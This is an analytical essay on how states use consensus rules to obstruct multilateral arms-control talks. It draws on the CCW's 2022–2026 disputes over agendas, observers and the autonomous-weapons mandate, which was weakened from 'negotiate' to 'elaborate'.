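# Procedural obstruction and free-riding blockers in multilateral technology negotiations

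## How a consensus forum decides, and why states want it that way

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. When they met for a week in Geneva in November 2026, many wanted to open negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the conference settled for vaguer wording. Ziegler (2026) described the outcome as a "minimal consensus" in the title of *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

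Procedural obstruction is the use of a rule such as consensus to stop a negotiation, or to empty it of content, without having to win the argument. A state that openly withholds consensus is a blocker. Other states may also want the talks to fail, but keep quiet and let the blocker take the blame. They are free-riders in the economist's sense, because they benefit without sharing the burden. Blockers and free-riders both depend on exactly how a forum (a standing body or conference with its own members and rules) reaches a decision.

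### What counts as consensus

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the usual definition of consensus, "the absence of any formal objection". *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by two officials of the UN's disarmament office (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), explains how this works in arms talks. A decision passes if no state formally objects, even if states dislike the text, and asking for a vote counts as an objection.

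At the CCW's 2006 review conference, for instance, one delegation thought a decision on explosive remnants of war (shells and bombs left unexploded after fighting) too weak on humanitarian grounds. According to the CCW record, it did not join the consensus but did not oppose adoption, and the decision stood. Similarly, in July 2025 the United States let a UN report on the security of information technology pass but dissociated itself from four paragraphs because it objected to references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals.

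Unanimity is stricter than consensus because every state has to say yes, but a unanimous vote can still fall short of consensus. In 2018 the states reviewing the UN's programme against the illicit trade in small arms approved their outcome document by 98 votes to none. However, two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition, and the conference had voted on those paragraphs separately, so Ebo and Prizeman do not count the document as a consensus text in the strict sense.

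Some forums have a voting fallback, which allows a vote once efforts to reach consensus have failed. At the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), if consensus on a matter of substance proves impossible, the president waits 48 hours and may then call a vote. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the states present and voting, including a majority of all states taking part in the conference. The rules do not define when all efforts to reach consensus have been exhausted, which gives the president considerable discretion. No president had used the fallback by February 2026. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without a substantive outcome, because most parties believed that a document adopted over objections would carry little political weight.

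### The decisions in order

A conference has to agree on many things before it reaches its subject. The CCW's *Final report* (2025) lists 21 items on the provisional agenda for the 2026 review conference. In the CCW, a single objection can block any step that needs a decision, though what the objector gains differs from step to step.

A meeting first needs a chair. In September 2025, three of the regional groups that the parties use to share out posts told the secretariat that they had no candidate to chair that year's meeting. A month later one of them, the Non-Aligned Movement, offered Uganda's ambassador, on the understanding that the parties would cut the meeting from three days to one and hold no general debate. The parties accepted by a silence procedure, in which a written proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. They lost two days of meeting time without anyone formally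 blocking anything.

The conference next adopts its agenda, then its rules of procedure. The CCW's review conferences of 2001 and 2016 also adopted their agenda first. The agenda lists the topics, and without it there is no formal item under which to propose a new treaty. The rules of procedure govern who may speak, what the president may do and how the conference keeps its records. A state that objects to either on the first morning prevents the formal meeting from starting. Russia did this with the agenda in 2026. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that Russia had refused to confirm the rules in 2024 unless the meeting restricted observers.

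Observers take part without a vote. They include states outside the treaty, the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups, and their rights vary. Under the CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the International Committee of the Red Cross may take part in the deliberations. Non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings, but they may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves, which in a body that works by consensus means that nobody objects.

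The conference then organises its work by agreeing on a timetable and setting up committees. In 2016 the CCW's parties set up one main committee to review the existing treaty and another to consider proposals for new protocols, the separate agreements on particular weapons attached to the convention. This step is usually routine in the CCW, but it has become the main obstacle in the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body that also sits in Geneva. Cartagena (2019), in *Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament*, points out that the body's rules require only a schedule of activities in its yearly programme of work. Since the mid-1990s its members have expected the programme to set up negotiating groups as well, so a state can prevent a treaty by rejecting the programme.

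The mandate sets what a negotiating body may produce, by when and how, and objecting states contest its wording. In 2023 the CCW's parties told their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are less than a draft, and "without prejudging its nature" leaves open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a political declaration. The group also had to adopt its report by consensus and send it to the 2026 review conference, which decides by consensus too. A single state could therefore block the same treaty when the parties wrote the mandate, when the group adopted its report, or when the conference took the report up.

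The final report comes last and records what the conference has decided. An objection at this point does the most harm to everyone else because there is no time left to bargain. At the 2022 NPT review conference, Russia withheld consensus on the final day over language about Ukraine, and four weeks of work ended without an outcome document.

### Four settings compared

Other UN bodies, and conferences outside the UN, treat a lone objection differently. Ebo and Prizeman and Cartagena together describe the main types.

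| Setting | Who decides | How | Source of the rule | What one objection does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties | Consensus | Custom | Stops any decision |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 members | Consensus, on procedure as well | Rule 18 of its rules of procedure | Stops any decision; agenda and programme of work need fresh consensus every year |
| First Committee of the UN General Assembly (disarmament and security) | All UN members | Vote, if a state asks for one | The General Assembly's rules | Leads to a vote |
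| A conference that writes its own rules, such as the Oslo conference on landmines (1997) | The states that attend | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote | Rules the host drafted for the occasion | Leads to a vote, if the objector insists |

The First Committee votes often. At its eightieth session, in 2025, it adopted 63 proposals, 49 of them by vote, and held 160 further votes on single paragraphs. But General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations, so a state that loses a vote loses fairly little. The rules alone do not explain how often a committee votes, because the Assembly's legal committee works under the same rules and by tradition seeks consensus.

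### Whether consensus in the CCW is a rule

Rule 18 of the Conference on Disarmament requires consensus, and members can change that rule only by consensus. The CCW's rules are less clear. The word "consensus" appears in none of the 52 rules in the 2006 draft, and rule 34 has the conference take its decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention". Article 8 has the parties adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself. According to Rosert (2021), *Majorities, Not Consensus*, the delegates of 1980 adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. In 1995 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that a procedure arrived at in this way created no rule for the future, and that the conference was free to choose another.

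The CCW's *Final Document* (2001) records that when the parties adopted their rules that year, the president affirmed that they "have proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never taken a decision by vote. This statement describes past practice and does not prohibit voting. Consensus is therefore a very settled practice among the parties, but it is a written requirement for the expert group, because the parties included the words "by consensus" in its mandates of 2023 and November 2026.

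Rosert would replace the consensus practice with a two-thirds majority. She notes that under the rules a majority of the parties makes a quorum, and that this would be enough for a procedural decision. But a quorum is the number of states that must be present, and it does not settle how they decide. The 2006 draft allows the conference to amend its rules "by a decision", and by custom its decisions need consensus. A state that wanted to keep its power to block would object to holding a vote on the change. The president could then rely on the 1995 legal opinion, and perhaps on rule 20, under which a president's ruling on a point of order stands unless the conference overrules it. The law seems to permit the change, but it is unclear whether enough parties would back a president who forced it.

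### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus argue that security rules work only if the states that must obey them have accepted them. A disarmament treaty removes no weapons if the states that own them don't join. Rosert, a critic of the CCW's practice, grants that states are more likely to comply with norms they have all agreed to.

Pakistan, a nuclear-armed member of the Conference on Disarmament, has said the Conference's strength is that all militarily significant states take part as equals and can "protect their vital security interests under the consensus rule". In the same undated statement on the UN's disarmament bodies, it called talk of better working methods an attempt to find "a procedural fix for a substantive security problem". On this view, states refuse a treaty because they think it would make them less safe, and a different voting rule would not change their minds.

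Cartagena traces the spread of consensus to the 1960s, when decolonisation brought many new states into the UN, and he sees it as a safeguard for them on matters of security. But the new states soon had a majority. The legal scholar Jonathan Charney, whom Cartagena quotes, wrote in 1978 that consensus keeps any group from dominating by "numerical superiority" and lets the outcome reflect real geopolitical power, while all states remain formally equal. Both accounts can be true, because consensus protects whichever state would lose a vote. In arms control that is quite often a great power, but small states that feel exposed also benefit when they stand alone.

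An outvoted state does not have to obey the treaty it voted against, since treaties bind only the states that join them. But it cannot escape the pressure that follows when most of the world has declared a weapon unacceptable. Ebo and Prizeman reasonably think that more flexible procedures could work for norms of humanitarian law, which many states can usefully endorse, but that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that possess them.

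Pakistan also argues that the same bodies, using the same methods, produced landmark treaties during the Cold War. They did, but in Cartagena's account the United States and the Soviet Union agreed first and their blocs followed. Those two states and Britain concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 in a three-state committee. Consensus among many states worked because few of them were really deciding. Pakistan is therefore right that the consensus rule alone did not cause the paralysis, but its critics can fairly reply that the conditions under which the rule worked are gone.

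Russia made a narrower defence of the consensus rule in 1996. The Conference on Disarmament had failed to agree on the nuclear test ban treaty, and supporters took the text to the General Assembly for a vote. Russia wrote that this departed from the Conference's established practice, but went along because the situation was exceptional and insisted that the vote must set no precedent. Australia, which had brought the text to the Assembly, said much the same, so even states willing to bypass the rule wanted to keep it.

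### The complaint

Critics rarely object to seeking agreement, but they complain that it has become a requirement. Mexico told the First Committee in October 2024 that states could no longer treat consensus as an imperative when it should be "a legitimate collective aspiration", and that the veto over procedure in the Conference on Disarmament always serves a few states. Campaign groups had made similar arguments for years. Article 36's *Statement on 'Ways of Work' delivered to the UN First Committee* (2013) asked states to treat consensus as a process of finding common ground for the vast majority. Acheson (2022) wrote in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* that the convention was turning into a "one-state forum".

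History gives them some support. In 1978 the General Assembly required consensus of the body that became the Conference on Disarmament, but asked the UN Disarmament Commission, a separate body for discussion, only to make every effort to reach consensus "in so far as possible". States understood then that consensus could be a goal without being a condition, and they still do when they write new rules. The parties to the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons can decide by a two-thirds vote, but they adopted every decision at their first three meetings by consensus. Evidently, a voting fallback need not stop states from seeking agreement.

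Critics sometimes overstate the damage, though. After the November 2026 conference, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, relayed a Guardian report that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. But the parties extended the convention to civil wars in 2001 and adopted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, in November 2003. The claim holds only for rules that ban or restrict the use of a kind of weapon, the last of which were the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and the tighter landmine rules of May 1996. Rosert calls Protocol V fairly weak because it leaves the clearing of unexploded munitions to the countries where they lie, not to the states that fired them.

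The vital-security argument for consensus is strongest when a state is about to accept limits on its own weapons. It is much weaker for decisions about an agenda or an observer's right to speak. Ebo and Prizeman therefore suggest that states consider keeping consensus for substantive decisions and dropping it for procedural ones, to the extent that the two can be distinguished.

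## Blocking at the start: the agenda, the programme of work and who may speak

Dropping consensus for procedural decisions, as Ebo and Prizeman suggest, would remove the easiest kind of blocking. A state can delay treaty negotiations by objecting to the agenda, the timetable or the list of speakers, without having to raise an objection to the treaty itself that others could answer.

Delay at the start helps the blocker because the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons meets for only ten days a year. Until a meeting adopts its agenda and confirms its rules, it can continue only informally, off the formal record and often without the public webcast. Reporters and campaign groups can then no longer see who objects to what, which helps states that prefer to object in private.

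A blocker can also demand concessions in exchange for letting the meeting start, since the other delegations have come to Geneva to hold it. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that any actor's ability to withhold agreement can give it "disproportionate leverage".

A delegation that is busy contesting procedure also need not defend its view of the weapon. This advantage is easy to exaggerate in Russia's case, because Russia argued the merits as well as raising procedural objections. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued in November 2026 that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also pointed to a 2024 working paper in which it had asked the expert group to balance humanitarian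 concerns against states' defence interests.

### An agenda refused: March 2022

The expert group met in Geneva from 7 to 11 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia refused to let the meeting begin formally. According to *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022), the Russian delegation complained of being "discriminated against" because sanctions made it harder for its experts to travel from Moscow.

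The other delegations rebutted the complaint over two days. Germany replied that Ukraine was the victim and that the sanctions were a consequence of Russia's illegal war. It granted that the journey might be less convenient than before, but said it was still possible and that Russia had chosen to send nobody from its capital. Switzerland, the host, said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom recalled that pandemic travel rules had kept it and a few other states away from the CCW's review conference the previous December, and that those states had not held up the conference as a result.

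None of this changed Russia's position. After two days the chair, Brazil's ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, switched the meeting to informal mode so that delegations could at least talk. The webcast then stopped. *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia*, by Stop Killer Robots, reports that the campaign, a coalition of groups that wants a treaty, asked for the streaming to continue. The chair supported the request, but Russia blocked it.

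Delegations still used the remaining three days to discuss three written proposals: a set of non-binding principles and good practices from the United States, Britain and four allies; a British plan for a document on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons; and a "roadmap" towards a new protocol from a group of mostly Latin American, African and Asian states. On the last afternoon Switzerland read out a joint statement for 23 states, which warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if its talks produced a result in proportion to the urgency. The discussion had no formal status, and Stop Killer Robots noticed less energy in the room because people expected Russia to go on blocking serious work. The campaign calculated that states had spent 20 per cent of the year's allotted time on whether to adopt the first item on the agenda.

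Both accounts come from organisations that want to take the subject out of the CCW and so have an interest in showing the forum at its worst, but their description of the quarrel is believable. Stars and Stripes' *Future of warfare could be a lot more grisly than Ukraine* (2022), which has no such stake, also described Ukrainian and Russian diplomats "launching strikes" at each other in the Palais des Nations that week. The evidence for the three informal days is thinner because, without a webcast, Acheson, who normally published detailed reports on these sessions, had to rely on second-hand accounts.

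### Ten days or twenty

A state can also limit a negotiation by restricting its meeting time. When the CCW's parties met in November 2022, most of them wanted the expert group to meet for 20 days in 2023. Russia wanted 10, and Acheson reported that it got its way. The parties later wrote the lower figure into the group's renewed mandate, which says the group "will meet for 10 days every year" (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2025). Anyone who wanted more time would then need a new consensus.

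An even smaller request failed at the same 2022 meeting. For years some parties had asked only to discuss how well Protocol III works, not to amend it. The protocol is the CCW's agreement on incendiary weapons, which set fire to objects or burn people. At the review conference of December 2021 Russia had refused to set aside a single day for the discussion, and in November 2022 it objected again. Acheson names Israel as well as Russia among the states that had repeatedly rejected such proposals, and adds that delegations debated for hours whether to cite the document number of an earlier report. Russia even objected to other parties' use of the word "blocking", saying that it does not appear in the rules of procedure.

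A state may sincerely want fewer meeting days, because its delegation is small or because the parties pay for the meetings. In 2017 unpaid contributions forced the CCW to cancel what would have been the expert group's first session. Meetings can also be shortened without any visible objector, as the parties' annual meeting was in November 2025. Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, reported that the shortened meeting dealt mainly with necessary administrative and procedural decisions. Lost time on its own is therefore poor evidence of obstruction. The 2022 dispute over incendiary weapons is stronger evidence, because a single day costs almost nothing and the refusal came year after year.

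### The programme of work in the Conference on Disarmament

In the Conference on Disarmament, blocking at the start has gone on for decades, and the yearly programme of work is the usual target. Four subjects compete for the main places in it. They are:

- nuclear disarmament;
- a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from which states make warheads;
- the prevention of an arms race in outer space;
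- guarantees to states without nuclear weapons that nobody will use such weapons against them.

Western states have generally put fissile material first. China and Russia have pressed for a treaty on outer space, and many non-aligned states have pressed for nuclear disarmament.

States tie these priorities together. Suppose state A will negotiate on fissile material but not on space weapons, while state B will negotiate on fissile material only if negotiations on space weapons start at the same time. B blocks a programme that covers only fissile material, and A blocks one that covers both subjects. No negotiations begin, even though both states are willing to negotiate on fissile material. With 65 members and four subjects, this deadlock can arise in many more ways, and one pair of states like A and B is enough to cause it.

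Tying subjects together is normal bargaining. Trade negotiators do it so that a country that loses on farm goods can win on services. It works when every party wants some part of the package more than it dislikes the rest. In the Conference, the major military powers have tended to prefer no treaty to a package that includes the treaty they fear, and a year without negotiations does them little harm. A delegation in this position never has to oppose disarmament, because it can call for a "balanced and comprehensive" programme of work, which every member claims to want, and reject each draft as unbalanced.

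Diplomats have tried to get round the problem by proposing to negotiate on some subjects and only discuss others. On 29 May 2009 the Conference adopted a programme under which one working group would negotiate a fissile material treaty, while others would discuss the remaining subjects. But the members still had to agree on the timetable and the chairs of the groups, and they failed to do so before the session ended that September. They had to start again in the new year, and this time Pakistan refused the fissile material talks. Because the Conference did adopt the 2009 programme, though it never carried it out, Acheson is slightly wrong to write, as many do, that it has not been able to adopt a programme of work since 1996.

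The yearly renewal makes this kind of blocking very easy. A state that joins the consensus in May can withhold it in August, when the groups need their chairs, or in January, when the programme expires with the old session. The presidency passes to another member every four weeks, so a president close to a compromise soon has to hand the file to a successor.

### Who may speak

Observers are a convenient target for a blocker because they cannot retaliate and most of what they may do depends on the parties' permission. At the July 2022 meeting of the CCW's expert group, Russia and India interrupted a campaign group's statement. The chair ruled in the campaign group's favour.

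This objection failed because it came after the meeting had started. Once a meeting has adopted its rules, a chair's ruling stands unless the meeting overturns it, so the objector has to win support from others. Before then, the objector has the advantage because work cannot start without its consent. A state that wants to silence observers therefore has a better chance if it objects before the rules are adopted than if it interrupts observers later.

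Russia did so at the CCW's next annual meetings. By Acheson's account, it had already repeatedly kept campaign groups out of informal meetings that used to be open to them. In November 2023 it objected to observers taking part in the annual meeting. As a result, the parties held the whole three-day meeting in informal mode and negotiated the outcome document entirely behind closed doors. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, from the disarmament programme for which Acheson and Varella write, called this unprecedented. The two tactics reinforce each other, because a dispute over observers pushes a meeting into informal mode, where observers have the weakest claim to a seat.

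A year later, the meeting of 13 to 15 November 2024 was also informal because Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure. Reaching Critical Will noted that Russia had obstructed campaign groups at earlier CCW meetings and in other disarmament bodies.

Talks in informal mode can still succeed. The closed meeting of 2023 agreed on a new mandate for the expert group, and diplomats find it easier to give up a public position in private. Informal mode mainly disadvantages people outside the room, who can no longer tell which state removed which phrase.

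In the Conference on Disarmament, the same dispute concerns states. About two-thirds of UN members are outside the Conference, and those that want to take part as observers must apply each year. Members decide on the requests by consensus, so a single member can exclude a country for reasons unrelated to disarmament, as Türkiye has done with Cyprus. Exclusion does the country little practical harm, because the Conference is not negotiating anything. But arguments over the requests take up working time, which is scarce because each president serves for only four weeks.

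The UN's working group on the security of information technology, which met from 2021 to 2025, let in organisations that already had consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council. Any other company, institute or campaign group could take part only if no state objected, and objecting states did not have to give a reason. In 2022 Russia used this rule to keep out more than two dozen organisations, and Ukraine used it against several Russian ones. These objections damaged the talks less than Russia's tactics in the CCW, because the meetings still went ahead on the record. But the rule also made exclusion easier, because a state can strike a name off a list with little explanation, while a state that stops a whole conference over observers has to justify itself to the other delegations.

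### November 2026

All of these methods were used together in Geneva in November 2026, in the days around the CCW's review conference. The parties to two of the convention's protocols, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps, held their annual conferences on 12 and 13 November. Løvold reported that at both conferences Russia would not accept the agenda, the rules or the timetable unless the parties set new limits on when observers could speak. Neither conference adopted an agenda.

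Russia's dispute was with the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since the first review conference in 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On the Friday, a Russian representative complained that the EU was still abusing its observer status "to politicise the discussion".

Russia said it would let the work go forward if observers spoke only in a single segment at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", and if the entire segment stopped whenever any party reported a breach. The last condition mattered most, because one sentence from the EU about Ukraine could end the session for the Red Cross and every campaign group still waiting to speak. The party that reported a breach would also decide whether one had occurred.

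Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members argued that it would "upend the powers" of the conference president, who normally decides whether a speaker is out of order. The United Kingdom also objected to the time slot, because putting observers at the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States and Panama objected to the conditions too.

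The American position shows that a state can side with observers and still oppose the treaty they have come to argue for. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), published on the morning the review conference opened, reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Washington could criticise Moscow's methods in public without undermining its own aim.

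Efforts to find a compromise over the weekend failed. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked adoption of the review conference's agenda at the opening session on Monday 16 November. The president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, had five days to settle the most disputed question in the convention's recent history.

The conference did get to the subject, as talks continued off camera. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Around the middle of the conference, according to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The drafting then moved into a closed-door meeting, which ran past 3 a.m. on Saturday and ended with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument of undecided legal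 status.

The lost opening does not explain this result, because Russia rejected the word "negotiate" on the last night and could have done the same after five full days of formal debate. The agenda dispute did use up hours that the majority needed, and it helped move the bargaining out of public view. Russia also benefited because the dispute over whether the conference would meet lowered expectations of what it would produce. By Monday evening, many delegations were relieved to be talking about autonomous weapons at all.

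### Telling obstruction from honest objection

States sometimes have good reasons to object to an agenda or a speaking order, and a chair who treats every objection as sabotage will antagonise states that could have been satisfied. The forum's records seldom show whether an objection is honest, because honest and obstructive objectors use the same words. Their behaviour over several days and several meetings is a better guide.

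| Question | Suggests an honest objection | Suggests obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the demand new? | The state raised it well before the meeting, or something has changed that explains it | The state accepted the practice for years and objects on the first morning |
| Does the demand fit the stated reason? | Granting it would solve the problem the state describes | Granting it would leave the problem where it was, or would hurt parties that did not cause it |
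| Does it shrink when others meet it? | The state narrows or drops the objection after an offer | The state finds another ground, or asks for more |
| Who gains from delay? | The objector wants a result from the meeting and loses time like everyone else | The objector would be content if the meeting produced nothing |

Who gains is the easiest question to answer, but the answer is the least reliable evidence. A state that opposes a treaty can have a real complaint about the meeting, and opponents gain from every delay, including those they did not cause. How a state's demand changes after an offer is much better evidence, because an honest objector loses nothing by accepting. This test requires someone to make a serious offer.

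Russia's travel complaint of March 2022 was new, but this does not count against Russia, because the cause was new too. Switzerland and the EU had closed their airspace to Russian airlines about a week before the expert group met, and Germany conceded that the journey had become less convenient. A delegation that could not bring its specialists would have had some reason to worry about formal discussions without them.

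Russia's demands fit its complaint poorly. Its experts were stuck in Moscow, yet it blocked the webcast that would have let them follow the meeting, and several delegations complained that their own colleagues at home could no longer follow. Informal mode fits the complaint a little better, since it kept a formal record from building up while Russia's specialists were away. But the group was not due to adopt its report until July, and Russia would have had another full week to object to any sentence in it.

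Russia still held up the formal opening after Switzerland gave an assurance that Russian officials could enter the country, which removed the most serious version of the problem. In July, with the sanctions still in force, the group met and produced a report, which suggests the difficulty had never been great enough to prevent a formal meeting. Russia also stood to gain from delay, since it opposed a binding treaty and was developing autonomous weapons. The inconvenience was real, but obstruction is a better explanation for Russia's conduct.

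The dispute of November 2026 is harder to judge. Russia was attacking a practice it had accepted for decades, but it had also done so in 2023 and 2024, so the objection was no surprise. It also had a reasonable argument. Under the CCW's rules, campaign groups need permission to speak, and the EU's observer seat gives its 27 members, all of them parties themselves, an extra speaker. A state condemned from that seat at every meeting can reasonably question that arrangement.

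But restricting observers would not have kept the war in Ukraine out of the meeting, if that was the aim, because each EU member state could have made the same speech as a party at any point in the day. The main losers would have been the Red Cross and the campaign groups, which Russia had not accused of anything comparable that week. A rule that lets any one party stop all the observers would also have remained in force after the war ended.

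The same fact also weakens the EU's position, because if its members could say everything from their own seats, they would have lost very little by accepting a slot at the end of the day. They refused mainly because of the power to stop the segment, and Ireland and Germany had the better argument on that point, since the damage would have outlasted the dispute. But a chair who had managed to separate the time slot from the power to stop speakers might have learned whether Russia's grievance was sincere. Accepting the time slot alone would have made the grievance look sincere, and few delegations would have gone on believing in it if Russia had refused.

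The strongest evidence that Russia's grievance was partly real is that it also blocked the annual conferences on mines and on explosive remnants of war. Nobody was proposing a treaty on autonomous weapons at those meetings, so delaying them brought Russia no obvious benefit on that subject. If Russia had cared only about stopping the treaty, it could have waited until Monday to object. Most likely, Russia was angry with the EU and would have started this dispute anyway, but was also quite happy for it to continue into the one week when delay served its position on autonomous weapons.

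## Blocking at the end: how one or two states rewrite a mandate

The dispute over observers took up many hours of the November 2026 conference, but treaty supporters lost their mandate a few words at a time during the closed-door drafting. Løvold, who favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, tracked the successive drafts, and other press reports match his account of the final text.

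### The positions beforehand

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the opening proposal, which was for an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee on new protocols, released a slower version, with 15 days of negotiation in 2027, 15 in 2028 and a draft protocol at the end.

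Both proposals used the word "protocol", which means the result would bind the states that join it. The 2023 mandate's word, "instrument", leaves that open. Many supporters had already accepted the looser word. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 29 October, 163 countries voted in the UN's First Committee to ask the CCW for negotiations on "an instrument". Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against even this looser request.

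Russia and the United States had explained their positions at a preparatory meeting on 8 September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia called the CCW "the best possible platform" for the subject and wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions". It saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought the methods of human control "should be left up to states to decide".

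The United States was less blunt. It asked for "almost certainly a multi-year mandate with more annual sessions", and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice, which would "directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". Ten weeks later the conference adopted almost the same phrase.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By the evening of Thursday, 19 November, all the operative parts of the proposed mandate were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". "Consider and formulate" came from the expert group's 2023 mandate, so choosing it would have meant carrying on as before.

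Delegates had also drafted a sentence under which the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Codifying law means writing down rules that states must already obey, so a treaty confined to that would add few duties. The sentence suited Russia and the United States, which both argue that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Løvold blames the two jointly for the changes but does not say which of them proposed which phrase.

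On Friday afternoon a new proposal offered negotiations on a "framework protocol". A framework treaty usually sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. The CCW is already a framework treaty with five protocols attached, and nobody in the room seemed to know what a framework protocol within it would be. Supporters kept the words "negotiate" and "protocol" but gave up much of the content. The protocol would "specify" and "codify" existing law and develop further rules only "where appropriate".

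During the night they also gave up the legal form. "Framework protocol" became "protocol", a brief improvement, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The next version dropped the presumption and left an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". The presumption was worth little, because adopting a protocol would need consensus in any case.

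A mixture of binding and non-binding parts has a precedent in Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, which has binding articles and an annex of voluntary good practice. Switzerland had said in September that it was open to such a mixture, and France wanted one too, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. As long as the mandate promised some binding elements, the result had to include a treaty of some kind.

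That promise disappeared at around 2 a.m. on Saturday, when the screen showed "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Removing "binding" was probably the largest loss of the night, because the mandate no longer required a treaty. Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later.

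The missing "binding" matters more than the change of verb, although the verb made the headlines. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. A mandate to "negotiate" doesn't guarantee an agreement, as the CCW's own history shows. In 2002 the parties told their experts to "negotiate an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and Protocol V followed a year later. In 2007 they told them to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, but by the end of 2011 the parties had agreed on nothing. Russia most likely resisted the word "negotiate" for political reasons, since a state that agrees to negotiate partly concedes that new rules may be needed.

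### Why the text moved mostly one way

Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, four of the seven sponsors, softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they did so because they feared leaving with nothing. They had some reason to worry, because the expert group had finished its mandate in September and its report left any future work for the review conference to decide by consensus. If the conference decided nothing, the group would have no meetings in 2027.

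A state that wants new rules loses something each year without them, while one content with existing law loses very little. By 2 a.m., the supporters of new rules therefore needed an agreement before morning much more than Russia did. Diplomats told the Guardian, whose report Bot Mutiny relayed, that Russia was deliberately filibustering while the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

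Each concession also became the starting point for the next round. Once the supporters had accepted an instrument with a presumption of a protocol, they could hardly demand a protocol again without appearing to reopen a settled point. Russia had accepted nothing, so it did not face this constraint. Each step looked small because tired delegates compare "provisions" with "elements", not with the draft of four weeks earlier.

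The opponents did make some concessions. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines but accepted two years and an "instrument". Russia accepted an end product, although it had wanted a forum for discussions.

Russia could have conceded more, because it also stood to lose if the conference ended with no mandate. It had said in September that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive", and failure would have strengthened the case for doing so. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, had warned in March of a breakaway treaty if the talks failed. But the threat had become less credible, because Brazil, Chile and Mexico had raised the possibility of another route in December 2021 and five years later nobody had opened treaty negotiations elsewhere.

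On Friday the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold calls this a two-level game, a term the political scientist Robert Putnam coined for bargaining with other governments and one's own side at the same time. A negotiator bound by instructions from home can leave the others to compromise, and because they cannot see those instructions, they cannot tell whether the limits are real or just convenient.

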